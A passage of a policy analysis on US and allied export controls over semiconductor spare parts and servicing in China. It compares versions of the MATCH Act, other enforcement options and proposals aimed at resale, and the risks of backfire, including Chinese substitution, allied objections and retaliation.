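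Prosecutors have to prove intent, which is hard when a part has passed through several intermediaries. Applied Materials received grand jury subpoenas but no criminal charge, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with them. For an established business, this can be worse than a fine. If a company earns $10 million a year from American goods, a three-year ban would cost it $30 million, so a $100,000 profit would be worth the risk only if the chance of being caught was below about 0.3%. A small broker has much less to lose. BIS can extend an order to related companies, but it must identify them first.

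US punishments have little effect on a seller inside China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a dealer who stays there is unlikely to face an American court. BIS cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no assets abroad. A denial order would stop law-abiding foreign suppliers from selling to the dealer, but a dealer who buys from Chinese fabs and auctions doesn't need those suppliers. If a dealer can expect almost no punishment, resale is profitable even when it is certain to be detected.

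There are exceptions. Dealers who travel can be arrested, as Lin Chen was in Chicago, and those with foreign bank accounts or overseas branches have assets to lose. Otherwise, the threat of punishment falls mainly on foreign companies, such as Exyte, that ship parts into China or arrange purchases there.

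## Which new rules would close the channel?

None of the proposals would do much to stop one Chinese company from selling a part to another. The MATCH Act, which congressional negotiators put into the annual defence bill in December 2026, goes furthest. The versions published in April would require a licence for almost any part going to an advanced Chinese fab, and for servicing the tools there. They would also extend those controls to Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments did not impose the same controls. Toolmakers and established dealers would probably comply, but small resellers might not, and hardly anyone has proposed rules for them.

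### Where the MATCH Act stands

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. Later that month, Baumgartner offered a complete rewrite of the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The substitute gave allies more time and shortened the list of equipment that the controls would cover automatically.

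Supporters then tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. Baumgartner drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* for this purpose. Its opening lines match those of the April substitute, so he probably worked from that version. In mid-July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the House passed its defence bill on 22 July, five weeks after the committee approved a Senate version.

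Until the last moment, it was unclear whether the final bill would include the act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But on the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might be postponed until 2027.

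Negotiators released the final text of the defense bill later that day. It includes the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Bloomberg report, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote within days. Techkoll reported in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) that the bill was before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, so the MATCH Act was not yet law on that date.

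The package gained some momentum from a dispute over AI chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) links its sudden progress to the questioning of Nvidia's chief executive.

The first reports on the final text mention the MATCH Act but don't give its terms, which negotiators may have changed. A 9 December report by the Dutch news agency ANP describes the same basic design as the April versions, in which the United States first presses its allies to tighten their controls, then imposes its own if diplomacy fails. The April versions are the best guide to the details.

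### Which parts and fabs the act would cover

Under the House substitute, BIS and the State Department would have 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, working with the Energy and Defense departments. A tool or component would qualify if China, or another country of concern such as Russia or Iran, did not make it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The substitute gives six examples for officials to consider:

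- electrostatic chucks;
- deep ultraviolet light sources;
- certain radio-frequency generators;
- impedance matching networks, which help a generator deliver its power to the plasma;
- certain optics;
- lasers.

Several of these would be among the hardest parts for Chinese fabs to replace. The examples don't include wafer stages or alignment sensors, which fabs have reportedly bought second-hand to upgrade their scanners, but officials could add them.

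Whatever the review found, the substitute would list everything in 3B001 and its specially designed components, and apparently every immersion scanner regardless of overlay. It would also list parts "incorporated into" certain tools that already need a licence for every buyer in China. Read literally, that wording could cover a general-purpose valve in a controlled etcher, because it does not repeat the "specially designed" test. BIS would have to settle in its regulations whether such parts are covered.

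A listed part would need a licence for sale to any buyer in China, and officials would refuse by default. The only exception would be for foreign-owned fabs already operating there when the act passed. A Chinese fab making chips for cars could no longer buy a listed light source without a licence, so it could no longer act as a lawful first buyer for a restricted fab.

The controls on "key" facilities would be much wider and would cover even the simplest parts. They would apply to Chinese-owned sites that make advanced chips, sites of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT that were already under American restrictions at the start of 2026, and all sites of Chinese toolmakers. An unlisted Chinese toolmaker can now buy an American EAR99 pump without a licence. Under the substitute, it would need a licence and would probably not get one.

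The substitute would also cover far more foreign-made parts. It would apply to any item that the United States could bring under the EAR, including items with any controlled American content and items containing a chip presumed to be made with American technology. A Japanese vacuum pump with a chip in its controller would be covered if it were going to SMIC, even though it appears on no control list today. Cymer and Gigaphoton would also need a licence to supply lasers to such fabs, a point ChinaTalk had left open.

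The three April versions differ considerably:

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify parts | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Tools covered from the start | All immersion scanners, some etching and deposition tools, and presumptively the rest of 3B993 | Much the same | 3B001, 3B002 and immersion scanners |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | Covered only where they make advanced chips or chipmaking tools |
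| Affiliates and research partners of named firms | Covered | Covered | No general rule |
| Policy on licences for parts | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| If an ally does not act | American controls extend automatically | Controls extend once officials certify that diplomacy has failed | American controls extend automatically |
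| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The Senate bill has the most precise test for a chokepoint part. A part would escape control only if China's output were sufficient and its quality comparable. Output would be sufficient only if it could meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. Quality would be comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese product. If Chinese companies made enough radio-frequency generators for the whole country, but TSMC would still choose an American one, the generators would stay controlled.

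The Senate bill and the original House bill apply their tests as of the day the act passes. The substitute drops that condition, which would make it easier to remove a part as Chinese manufacturers catch up.

The original House bill covers affiliates very broadly. It includes any facility that a named company has ever owned or controlled, so a fab would stay covered even if it were sold. It also includes the facilities of any organisation, in any country, that has a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Taken literally, this clause could make a European university laboratory a restricted buyer because of one joint project. The substitute avoids that problem, but it no longer covers a Huawei affiliate that makes only older chips and passes parts to an advanced fab.

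### Servicing and the deadline for allies

All three versions define servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, software updates, remote troubleshooting, training and passing on good maintenance practice. Under the substitute, anyone who serviced a covered item at a key facility would need a licence. This would extend controls to the engineer's labour, which Dutch and Japanese law does not control. A Dutch engineer would need a licence to recalibrate a 1980i on one of SMIC's advanced lines, even if the job needed no new part.

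The original House bill would require officials to refuse licences for servicing. The substitute's main clause on servicing would only require a licence, but officials would later have to certify to Congress that they review servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as applications for parts.

American diplomats would begin asking allied governments for matching controls as soon as the act passed. If the president signed the substitute's terms into law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027 to match them, or 27 October with the extension. Chinese fabs could stock up in the meantime. A fab that doubled its orders for those eight months would gain roughly eight months' extra supply. Officials could grant the extension only if they told Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, but this requirement refers to chokepoint equipment, not ordinary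 parts.

After the deadline, the two House versions would extend American controls unless officials certified that every allied supplier had matched them. The Senate bill would extend them only if officials certified, country by country, that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands might put off that finding, even if it meant missing a legal deadline.

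The substitute also leaves some room for delay. Under one clause, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic extension, and a reluctant administration could cite it as a reason to wait. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament on 9 December that the act might pass without being carried out. Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration would first have to form its own view on implementation. ASML would like that to be true, but the April texts give his point some support.

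The Dutch government is still trying to stop the act. Two ministers have travelled to Washington to discuss it, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was due to join the talks the following week, according to EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026). If an ally adopted equivalent controls, officials could lift the American controls on goods shipped from that country. They would have 60 days to restore those controls if they found that the ally had weakened its rules or begun to grant licences too freely.

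### What the act would leave open

The act would make many more sales illegal but give investigators few new ways to find them. An intermediary who already lies about the final buyer could tell the same lie under the new rules. That lie would work less well for chokepoint parts, since even an older fab would need a licence, but as well as before for a general-purpose pump.

Dealers could also move to a country that makes no chokepoint equipment. The substitute extends American controls to goods leaving countries that make such equipment and have not matched the rules. Singapore and Malaysia would probably count, because toolmakers have factories there. American-made parts shipped from a country without this industry would still need a licence, but some foreign-made parts might not. The substitute also directs officials to place key facilities under "comprehensive" American restrictions. BIS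 could use that instruction to close the gap, but "comprehensive" is undefined.

Some parts may stay outside the act. A Korean rubber seal, for example, contains no chip and may contain no American parts or materials. If its factory also uses no essential American equipment, BIS would have no obvious basis for controlling it.

The substitute covers goods already in China unevenly. Its country-wide controls include transfers within China, so a fab could need a licence to sell a used immersion scanner to another fab. But the clause that extends controls over ordinary parts for advanced fabs mentions only exports and re-exports, so it might not cover a Japanese pump already in a Shanghai warehouse. An American pump in the same warehouse would still be controlled under existing rules.

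Foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would also keep receiving parts. The exemption protects companies that the US government does not want to harm, but any fab that lawfully receives parts is a possible source of resale.

The substitute would have BIS explain the new rules and penalties in a letter to the heads of companies that make chokepoint equipment and components. Dealers, auctioneers and independent repairers would not get the letter unless they also made these goods.

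### What BIS could do without Congress

BIS already has the legal power to do much of what the act requires. It introduced the current controls through its own regulations and could widen them the same way.

Closing the channel could start with country-wide controls on more parts. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment for all of China rather than for named companies. McGuire argued similarly in his testimony the following month. For spare parts, the obvious change would be to add specially designed components to the heading of 3B993. A wafer stage made only for a 1980i would then need an American licence for any Chinese buyer, as it already needs a Dutch one. This would stop an older, unlisted fab from lawfully importing the stage from the United States to use or pass on. The change would not affect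 general-purpose pumps and seals.

Another approach is to use the lists of restricted companies. The suspended rule on affiliates, which is due to return in January, would cover an ordinary SMIC subsidiary but not a fab owned by a local government fund, even if that fab worked closely with Huawei. BIS can add such companies by name, but it must first identify them, and registering a new company takes far less time than investigating one. The affiliates rule would most affect careful foreign suppliers, who would have to find out who owned each customer.

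BIS could also end the exemption for 33 allied countries, which the House substitute mentions as one way to extend American control. A Japanese toolmaker would then need an American licence to ship a listed part from its Malaysian factory to a footnote 5 fab. This would reduce the lawful supply from toolmakers but restrict resale less, because local dealers in Malaysia already need a licence for most such sales. The resellers newly affected would mainly be dealers in exempt countries such as Germany and Japan.

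The Select Committee also called for restrictions on components that Chinese companies could use to build their own tools. A ban that included EAR99 items and had allied support would go well beyond the current American rule. It would affect companies like Yuliangsheng that are trying to move from a few prototypes to regular production. But it would not stop the use of any Zeiss lenses already in China, whether inside ASML scanners or held as spares.

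McGuire's most unusual proposal relies on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing with goods they know were exported illegally. He wants BIS to presume that advanced Chinese fabs hold unlawfully obtained equipment. Repairers could then no longer defend themselves by saying they had not seen a tool's export papers. Anyone asked to service an American etcher at one of these fabs would have to show that it had arrived lawfully, obtain permission or refuse the work.

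The proposal could also reach parts that the EAR do not cover. BIS may have no control over a Korean seal, but fitting it to an illegally exported etcher counts as servicing the etcher. The House substitute refers to General Prohibition 10 three times as a possible way to extend controls, so the idea has some support in Congress.

BIS set a precedent in May 2025, when it warned in guidance that Chinese companies had probably broken American rules in making certain advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors. Companies that used those chips without authorisation risked penalties under General Prohibition 10.

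The evidence for a similar presumption about tools varies from fab to fab. It is strongest for SMIC, because BIS has found that Applied Materials supplied it illegally. But SMIC also bought many American tools lawfully before BIS added it to the Entity List. BIS has made no comparable finding about other fabs. It would need to let repairers rebut the presumption with export records, which toolmakers have but independent repairers usually don't. The presumption would therefore deter foreign repair companies more than toolmakers, and would have almost no effect on a Chinese engineer who never leaves the country.

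### Rules aimed at resale itself

All these measures control parts by what they are, who buys them or how the buyer uses them. A different approach would regulate parts traders. Most of the measures below have no known sponsor, at least for chipmaking parts.

Governments could require parts dealers to register, as the United States already requires arms brokers to register with the State Department. Registered dealers might have to keep sales records for five years and open them to inspectors. Toolmakers and fabs could then refuse to sell surplus equipment to anyone unregistered. This would make it harder to set up a new trading company for every few sales, but a dealer inside China could ignore the system and buy from Chinese fabs. No government appears to have proposed such a register.

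Under serial-number reporting, sellers of stages, lasers and generators would report each part's number and new owner to a central register that inspectors could check. If a part later appeared at another fab, investigators could look up its last reported owner. Toolmakers could also report the numbers they see, because parts often come back to them for repair. The register would be useful for a few thousand expensive modules but not for seals.

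Nobody seems to have proposed such a register for chipmaking parts. The closest equivalent is the Chip Security Act, one of the two AI chip bills in the defence package. As first introduced, it would have required a way to check the location of exported AI chips. A wafer stage's location can't be checked in a similar way unless the scanner is connected to ASML.

Governments could also require approval before anyone resold a used tool. The MATCH Act would partly do this, since its country-wide controls cover transfers inside China. It would be quicker to write this requirement into each new export licence. The Dutch minister can already attach conditions to licences, so the Netherlands could forbid the buyer of a new scanner from selling it, or any major module, without permission. This would not cover machines already in China that left the Netherlands without such a condition.

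Requiring approval could still affect the auctions that international banks reportedly run. A bank with offices in New York or Amsterdam has a lot to lose from an illegal sale and would probably ask for permission, but a Chinese liquidator with no business abroad might not.

Toolmakers or governments could buy retired modules and destroy them. This would work best outside China, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where fabs retire tools and dealers break them up. ASML already buys back scanners, but it resells them instead of destroying them.

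The main difficulty would be the price. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dealer can get $300,000 for a used stage from an ordinary fab and $500,000 from an intermediary acting for a restricted one. A buyer who wants to destroy the stage has to offer more than $500,000, so 50 stages would cost over $25 million. A government could afford that, but each purchase makes the remaining stages scarcer and more expensive, which also hurts ordinary fabs that depend on used parts. Nobody appears to have proposed such a scheme.

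In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report export violations 10 to 30% of the resulting fine. It mainly targets AI chip smuggling, but the same approach could bring in reports about spare parts. At the rate BIS fined Haas Automation, a tip about one sale of parts would have earned $3,700 to $11,100, and a tip about a whole business would have earned far more.

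However, a share of the fine is worth nothing if BIS cannot collect the fine. An employee of a Singapore dealer with American customers might earn a large reward, but an employee of a dealer in Wuhan would take a serious legal risk and probably receive nothing. In China, a fixed payment for useful information, made whether or not a fine followed, would work better.

The most conventional proposal is Kessler's request for more enforcement money. More technical staff would help investigators decide faster whether a circuit board needed a licence. More officials in Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea could visit dealers who now have little reason to expect one. Extra staff would make less difference in China, where Beijing's conditions limit every check.

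### Measures against routes

The table gives estimates of how much each measure would reduce supply through the five routes described earlier, if governments adopted only that measure and enforced it with roughly their present powers. "Much" means the measure would probably remove most of the supply. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how many parts take each route. Auctions and copies have the lowest ratings because much of the auctioning and copying takes place inside China.

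| Measure | Proposed by | Intermediaries abroad | Dismantled machines | Auctions in China | Affiliates | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act, House substitute | Baumgartner | Some | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Country-wide controls on more parts | Select Committee, McGuire, MATCH Act | Some | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Listing all affiliates | BIS (rule suspended), original House bill | Little | Little | Little | Much | None |
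| Ending the allied exemption | House substitute, as an option | Little | Little | None | Little | None |
| Barring allied parts to Chinese toolmakers | Select Committee, MATCH Act | Some | Little | None | Some | Some |
| Presumption under General Prohibition 10 | McGuire; House substitute cites the rule | Some | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Dealer registration | Nobody known | Some | Some | None | None | None |
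| Serial-number reporting | Nobody known, for parts | Some | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Approval for resale of used tools | MATCH Act, for listed tools | Little | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Buying and destroying retired modules | Nobody known | Some | Much | Little | None | Little |
| Rewards for informants | Rounds and Warner | Some | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| More enforcement staff | Kessler | Some | Some | Little | Little | None |

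## Could cutting off parts backfire?

Ending official servicing could backfire, because it would give Chinese parts makers customers they struggle to win today and antagonise the Netherlands, whose cooperation the controls depend on. Policing resale is less risky, because toolmakers would keep their Chinese contracts and might sell more parts. China could retaliate against either policy.

### A guaranteed market for Chinese parts

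Fabs are cautious about unproven parts because a faulty valve can spoil wafers worth far more than the valve. While a fab can still buy the original part, a Chinese manufacturer may find it hard to get even a trial for its substitute. A cutoff would leave the fab with much less choice. The manufacturer would then gain orders and, perhaps more importantly, learn how its part performs in production.

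Van der Lugt made a similar argument about whole scanners in July 2026, when Aishengna's immersion machine became public. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that she said American controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography", and that Chinese firms already doubted they could rely on Dutch technology in the long run. Investors seemed to share some of this concern. ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days, although JPMorgan analysts expected little damage even in the medium term.

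*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed reply, using data up to 2024. It points out that China set out to replace foreign tools well before the United States restricted them. A Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 called for Chinese-made immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. China also came to dominate the market for machines that make solar cells, although the United States never controlled those machines. CSIS concludes that progress depends mainly on how hard a product is to make. The immersion scanner fits that conclusion, since Aishengna reportedly began mass production well over a year after the target date, despite years of subsidies.

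CSIS accepts that controls made Chinese companies more eager to replace foreign suppliers. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology because they feared a future cutoff, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC yet. Chinese fabs would therefore probably keep looking for local parts even if the US didn't restrict parts now, which weakens the case for holding back. CSIS also distinguishes wanting to make a tool from being able to make one. The controls of 2022 and 2023 made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get American components and advice, and their research spending grew more slowly afterwards, though still fast.

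Later figures are less favourable to CSIS. It calculated that Chinese companies supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15%. For 2026, Deutsche Bank expects just four Chinese toolmakers to take 25 to 30% of a $28 billion market, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). The Chinese share could approach 40% if lithography and measuring tools are excluded. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a study that credits the controls with some of China's progress.

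Chinese toolmakers have therefore at least nearly doubled their share in three years, when the controls were at their strictest. That doesn't prove the controls were responsible, because the Chinese government was also subsidising the industry heavily and nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without controls. But CSIS's evidence ends too early to rule out a large effect.

The effect of cutting off spare parts probably depends on the part. Chinese companies can already make many pumps and valves, but they lack customers willing to try them, and a cutoff would supply those customers. A cutoff would also bring willing customers to Chinese makers of projection lenses, but they still couldn't make a lens good enough for an ASML scanner. The MATCH Act's test for chokepoint parts reflects this difference, but its wider controls on advanced fabs do not.

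CSIS warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. A cutoff announced months in advance could have this problem, because it would let fabs stockpile parts again while Chinese suppliers prepared to take over. CSIS notes that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were still working through the equipment and spare parts they had bought early.

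### The abandoned scanners

The engineer @lithos_graphein believes that a ban on servicing would give away the technology it is meant to protect. If ASML had to abandon the roughly 350 immersion scanners in China, which the engineer estimates are worth more than $25 billion, Aishengna could service them, take them apart and copy them piece by piece.

The physical part of this argument is the weaker one, because Chinese engineers are already dismantling ASML's machines. Reuters described graduates in Shenzhen taking scanner components apart under cameras, and CSIS mentions "aggressive reverse engineering of purchased Western equipment". Copying a component requires only a few examples, so engineers who had dismantled two of the fleet's 350 scanners would learn little more about the parts themselves from the other 348.

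ASML's presence may still protect its newer models. Reuters' sources spoke of salvaging parts from older machines. A fab that handed a working 2100i to a rival toolmaker would risk losing ASML's support for all its other scanners, and ASML's engineers would probably notice that the machine was missing. After a cutoff, the fab would have no support to lose. It would still be reluctant to give up a machine it couldn't replace, but the Chinese government could compensate it or order it to cooperate.

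The engineer considers the scanners' data even more valuable than their hardware. The machines continually generate data that the fabs cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. This objection is harder to dismiss, because taking a stage apart shows how ASML built it, but records from hundreds of stages in daily use could show how they drift, which components fail first and which corrections work. Nothing reported about the Shenzhen laboratory suggests that it has such records.

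Before leaving, ASML might be able to encrypt the data, erase it or disable the software that collects it, so a Chinese company might not be able to read it. There is no public information on how well these measures would work, or on whether ASML would be willing to use them on paying customers.

The amount of new data would also depend on how long the scanners kept running. If most of them failed within a year, as some experts predict, they would produce little new data, although their stored records and hardware would remain. If they ran for many years, a Chinese toolmaker could learn much more, but the ban would have reduced chip production less. A cutoff is therefore unlikely both to reduce chip production sharply and to give a Chinese toolmaker a lot of new data.

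@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, would prefer to let China keep buying some immersion scanners, arguing that no Chinese start-up could compete with them. But SMIC is already testing a Chinese scanner, even though ASML can still sell to China. Testing is a long way from regular production, but the availability of ASML's machines has not stopped Chinese companies from trying, and the state can support them for as long as it likes. Because the engineer is pseudonymous, readers also cannot check for a commercial interest in the outcome.

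### The cost to allies and their companies

The Dutch government's main objection is that, under the MATCH Act, American law could stop a Dutch engineer from repairing a Dutch machine in China, even if Dutch law allowed the work. Trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, and said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU. The government had already told Politico that the act's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

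The Dutch parliament then wrote to the US Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch Prime Minister Jetten called the proposal "extremely unwise" when he appeared beside French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris.

Allies have resisted American sanctions before. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less provocative, because Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years and both have tacitly accepted some use of the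 foreign direct product rule. It also considers the act a small grievance compared with American threats to annex Greenland.

That may underestimate how strongly the Dutch feel, though lobbying and letters are still much milder than the orders European governments gave in 1982. The practical danger is a loss of cooperation. Dutch Customs sees export papers that American investigators do not. The Dutch government might be slower to share them if it felt bullied by an American ban, and diverted parts could then be harder to trace.

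The companies have a lot of revenue at stake. ASML expects about €9 billion in revenue from China in 2026, a fifth of its total. Applied Materials made $8.53 billion in sales there in its 2025 financial year, or 30% of its total, according to Reuters, and Tokyo Electron earned about a third of its revenue in China in the year to March 2026. These figures include sales of new machines; parts and servicing account for much less.

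ASML earned about €8.55 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrades in the first nine months of 2026. If China's share of that matched its share of ASML's total sales, about €1.7 billion came from China. The real number is probably lower, because the worldwide figure includes work on EUV scanners. The same calculation for Tokyo Electron gives a rough upper estimate of ¥210 billion a year. A ban limited to advanced fabs would put only part of either sum at risk.

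ASML could absorb such a loss at present. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was €5 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from worldwide demand for wafers, wherever fabs make them. If China bought fewer scanners, fabs elsewhere might therefore buy more. Service revenue can't move elsewhere in the same way, because a scanner in Shanghai needs its laser replaced there, and ASML loses the income if it cannot do the job.

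American toolmakers complain that they already bear such losses while allied competitors do not. Applied Materials put its losses at $400 million in 2025, and ChinaTalk presents fairness as one of the main arguments for the MATCH Act. In another sign of unequal treatment, CSIS found that the three large American toolmakers sold $1.60 of equipment in China in 2021 for every dollar of such equipment that the United States exported there, and $3.10 in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that much of the shift to factories abroad began as a lawful way to avoid controls on goods shipped from the United States. Some Chinese customers now require suppliers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

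The complaint is reasonable, but the MATCH Act would restore little of the lost business. It would stop Tokyo Electron from servicing SMIC's etchers without letting Applied Materials return. American companies would benefit mainly because their Japanese competitor would no longer profit from their absence. Much of the work would probably go to Chinese companies such as Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which are strongest in the types of tools American firms sell.

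### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

Two South Korean memory makers run large fabs in China and need many of the same parts as their Chinese competitors. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. All three sites rely heavily on American etching tools.

In 2023 the Commerce Department made these fabs "validated end users", which let them import certain controlled American equipment without individual licences. It revoked that status in 2025 and then gave both companies a licence for 2026 only. Licences for 2027 had still not arrived on 9 December, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026).

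Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND fabs through 2027 despite the uncertainty, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. Samsung said it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026).

Slow licensing may already have lost the United States a large investment. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American memory business, had planned to spend $45 billion on two fabs in New York State, using income from a larger Dalian plant. In November, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was holding back approval for American tools at Dalian. 권 cites a Reuters report of 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan because of the delay. Solidigm says only that it is considering various options and has not decided. The dispute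 concerns new tools, but a delayed licence for a critical spare part could stop a production line much sooner.

Fear of losing access to parts may be helping Chinese toolmakers. Three people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating etching equipment from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, for their fabs in China. Two of them said the tests began about two years ago. The companies worried that future American rules might stop them from repairing or replacing their Western tools, so they wanted Chinese suppliers in reserve. Samsung denied testing or considering AMEC equipment for its Chinese factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

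The tests had not led to any decision on wider use, but approval from either company would be a valuable endorsement for AMEC, whose machines YMTC already uses. Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30% less than established foreign ones, according to the research firm TechInsights, so a fab that tried one as insurance might keep buying them.

In July, however, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) reported that both companies were replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean and American ones. The two accounts could both be true if the companies want local suppliers for their fabs in China but fewer Chinese suppliers elsewhere, or if their policies differ by tool. Either way, fear of American controls is influencing what they buy, but it is too early to say that it is pushing them towards Chinese suppliers.

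Congress appears to have accepted part of this objection. The final defence bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs from the new country-wide controls on equipment, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). To qualify, a fab's owner must have its headquarters and ultimate parent outside China and other countries of concern. McGuire told Reuters that the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill. The exemption should spare the Korean fabs the new restrictions, but they will still need their annual licences.

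### How China could retaliate

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, including those in the motors that move a scanner's wafer stage. It has used its control of these and other materials against foreign governments several times.

- **July 2023:** China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on scanners.
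- **December 2024:** It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after BIS announced its new chipmaking controls.
- **April 2025:** It began to require licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and the resulting shortage of magnets interrupted some car production.
- **October 2025:** It announced much broader rare-earth rules, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Exports for making advanced chips, or the tools that produce them, would have needed case-by-case approval.

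The last of these matters most for spare parts. It came ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule, which China's commerce ministry cited among its grievances. The trade truce of November 2025 suspended both sets of measures. Beijing had other complaints, including new American port fees, so the affiliates rule was probably only part of the cause. But the episode shows that even a measure against evasion can contribute to a serious trade dispute if it affects thousands of companies.

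China can also put pressure on the Netherlands directly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left carmakers short of basic chips. If the Netherlands adopted American rules on servicing, it could face similar retaliation.

Chinese restrictions may increasingly cover technology as well as materials. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft rule that would require Beijing's approval to export a method of bonding wafers for NAND memory. The rule could disrupt reported agreements for Samsung and SK hynix to license YMTC's patents. Nothing so far links the draft to the MATCH Act.

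ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might react less strongly to a law than to a presidential decision, since American negotiators could say that Congress had left them no choice. It argues that the administration suffered little when Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union in 1974. The comparison is only partly convincing. Beijing would still have reason to press the administration, because the president can veto the defence bill and BIS would write the detailed rules. ChinaTalk accepts that China might restrict rare earths anyway. The timing is also awkward, because the American suspension of the affiliates rule ends on 10 January 2027, possibly only weeks after the MATCH Act becomes law.

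### Policing resale or ending servicing

The table shows the two policies separately. Its ratings are judgements, and they assume that a servicing ban would cover advanced Chinese fabs and that the Dutch and Japanese companies would obey it.

| Risk | Ending official servicing | Policing illegal resale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth of Chinese parts makers | High for pumps and valves, lower for lenses | Moderate where toolmakers have already left, otherwise low |
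| Loss of technical knowledge | Moderate; depends mainly on the scanners' data | None, and fewer parts would reach copyists |
| Cost to allies and toolmakers | High | Low; toolmakers might gain sales |
| Harm to foreign-owned fabs in China | Low with an exemption, high without one | Low; more checks when they sell used equipment |
| Chinese retaliation | Likely | Possible, especially against broad rules |

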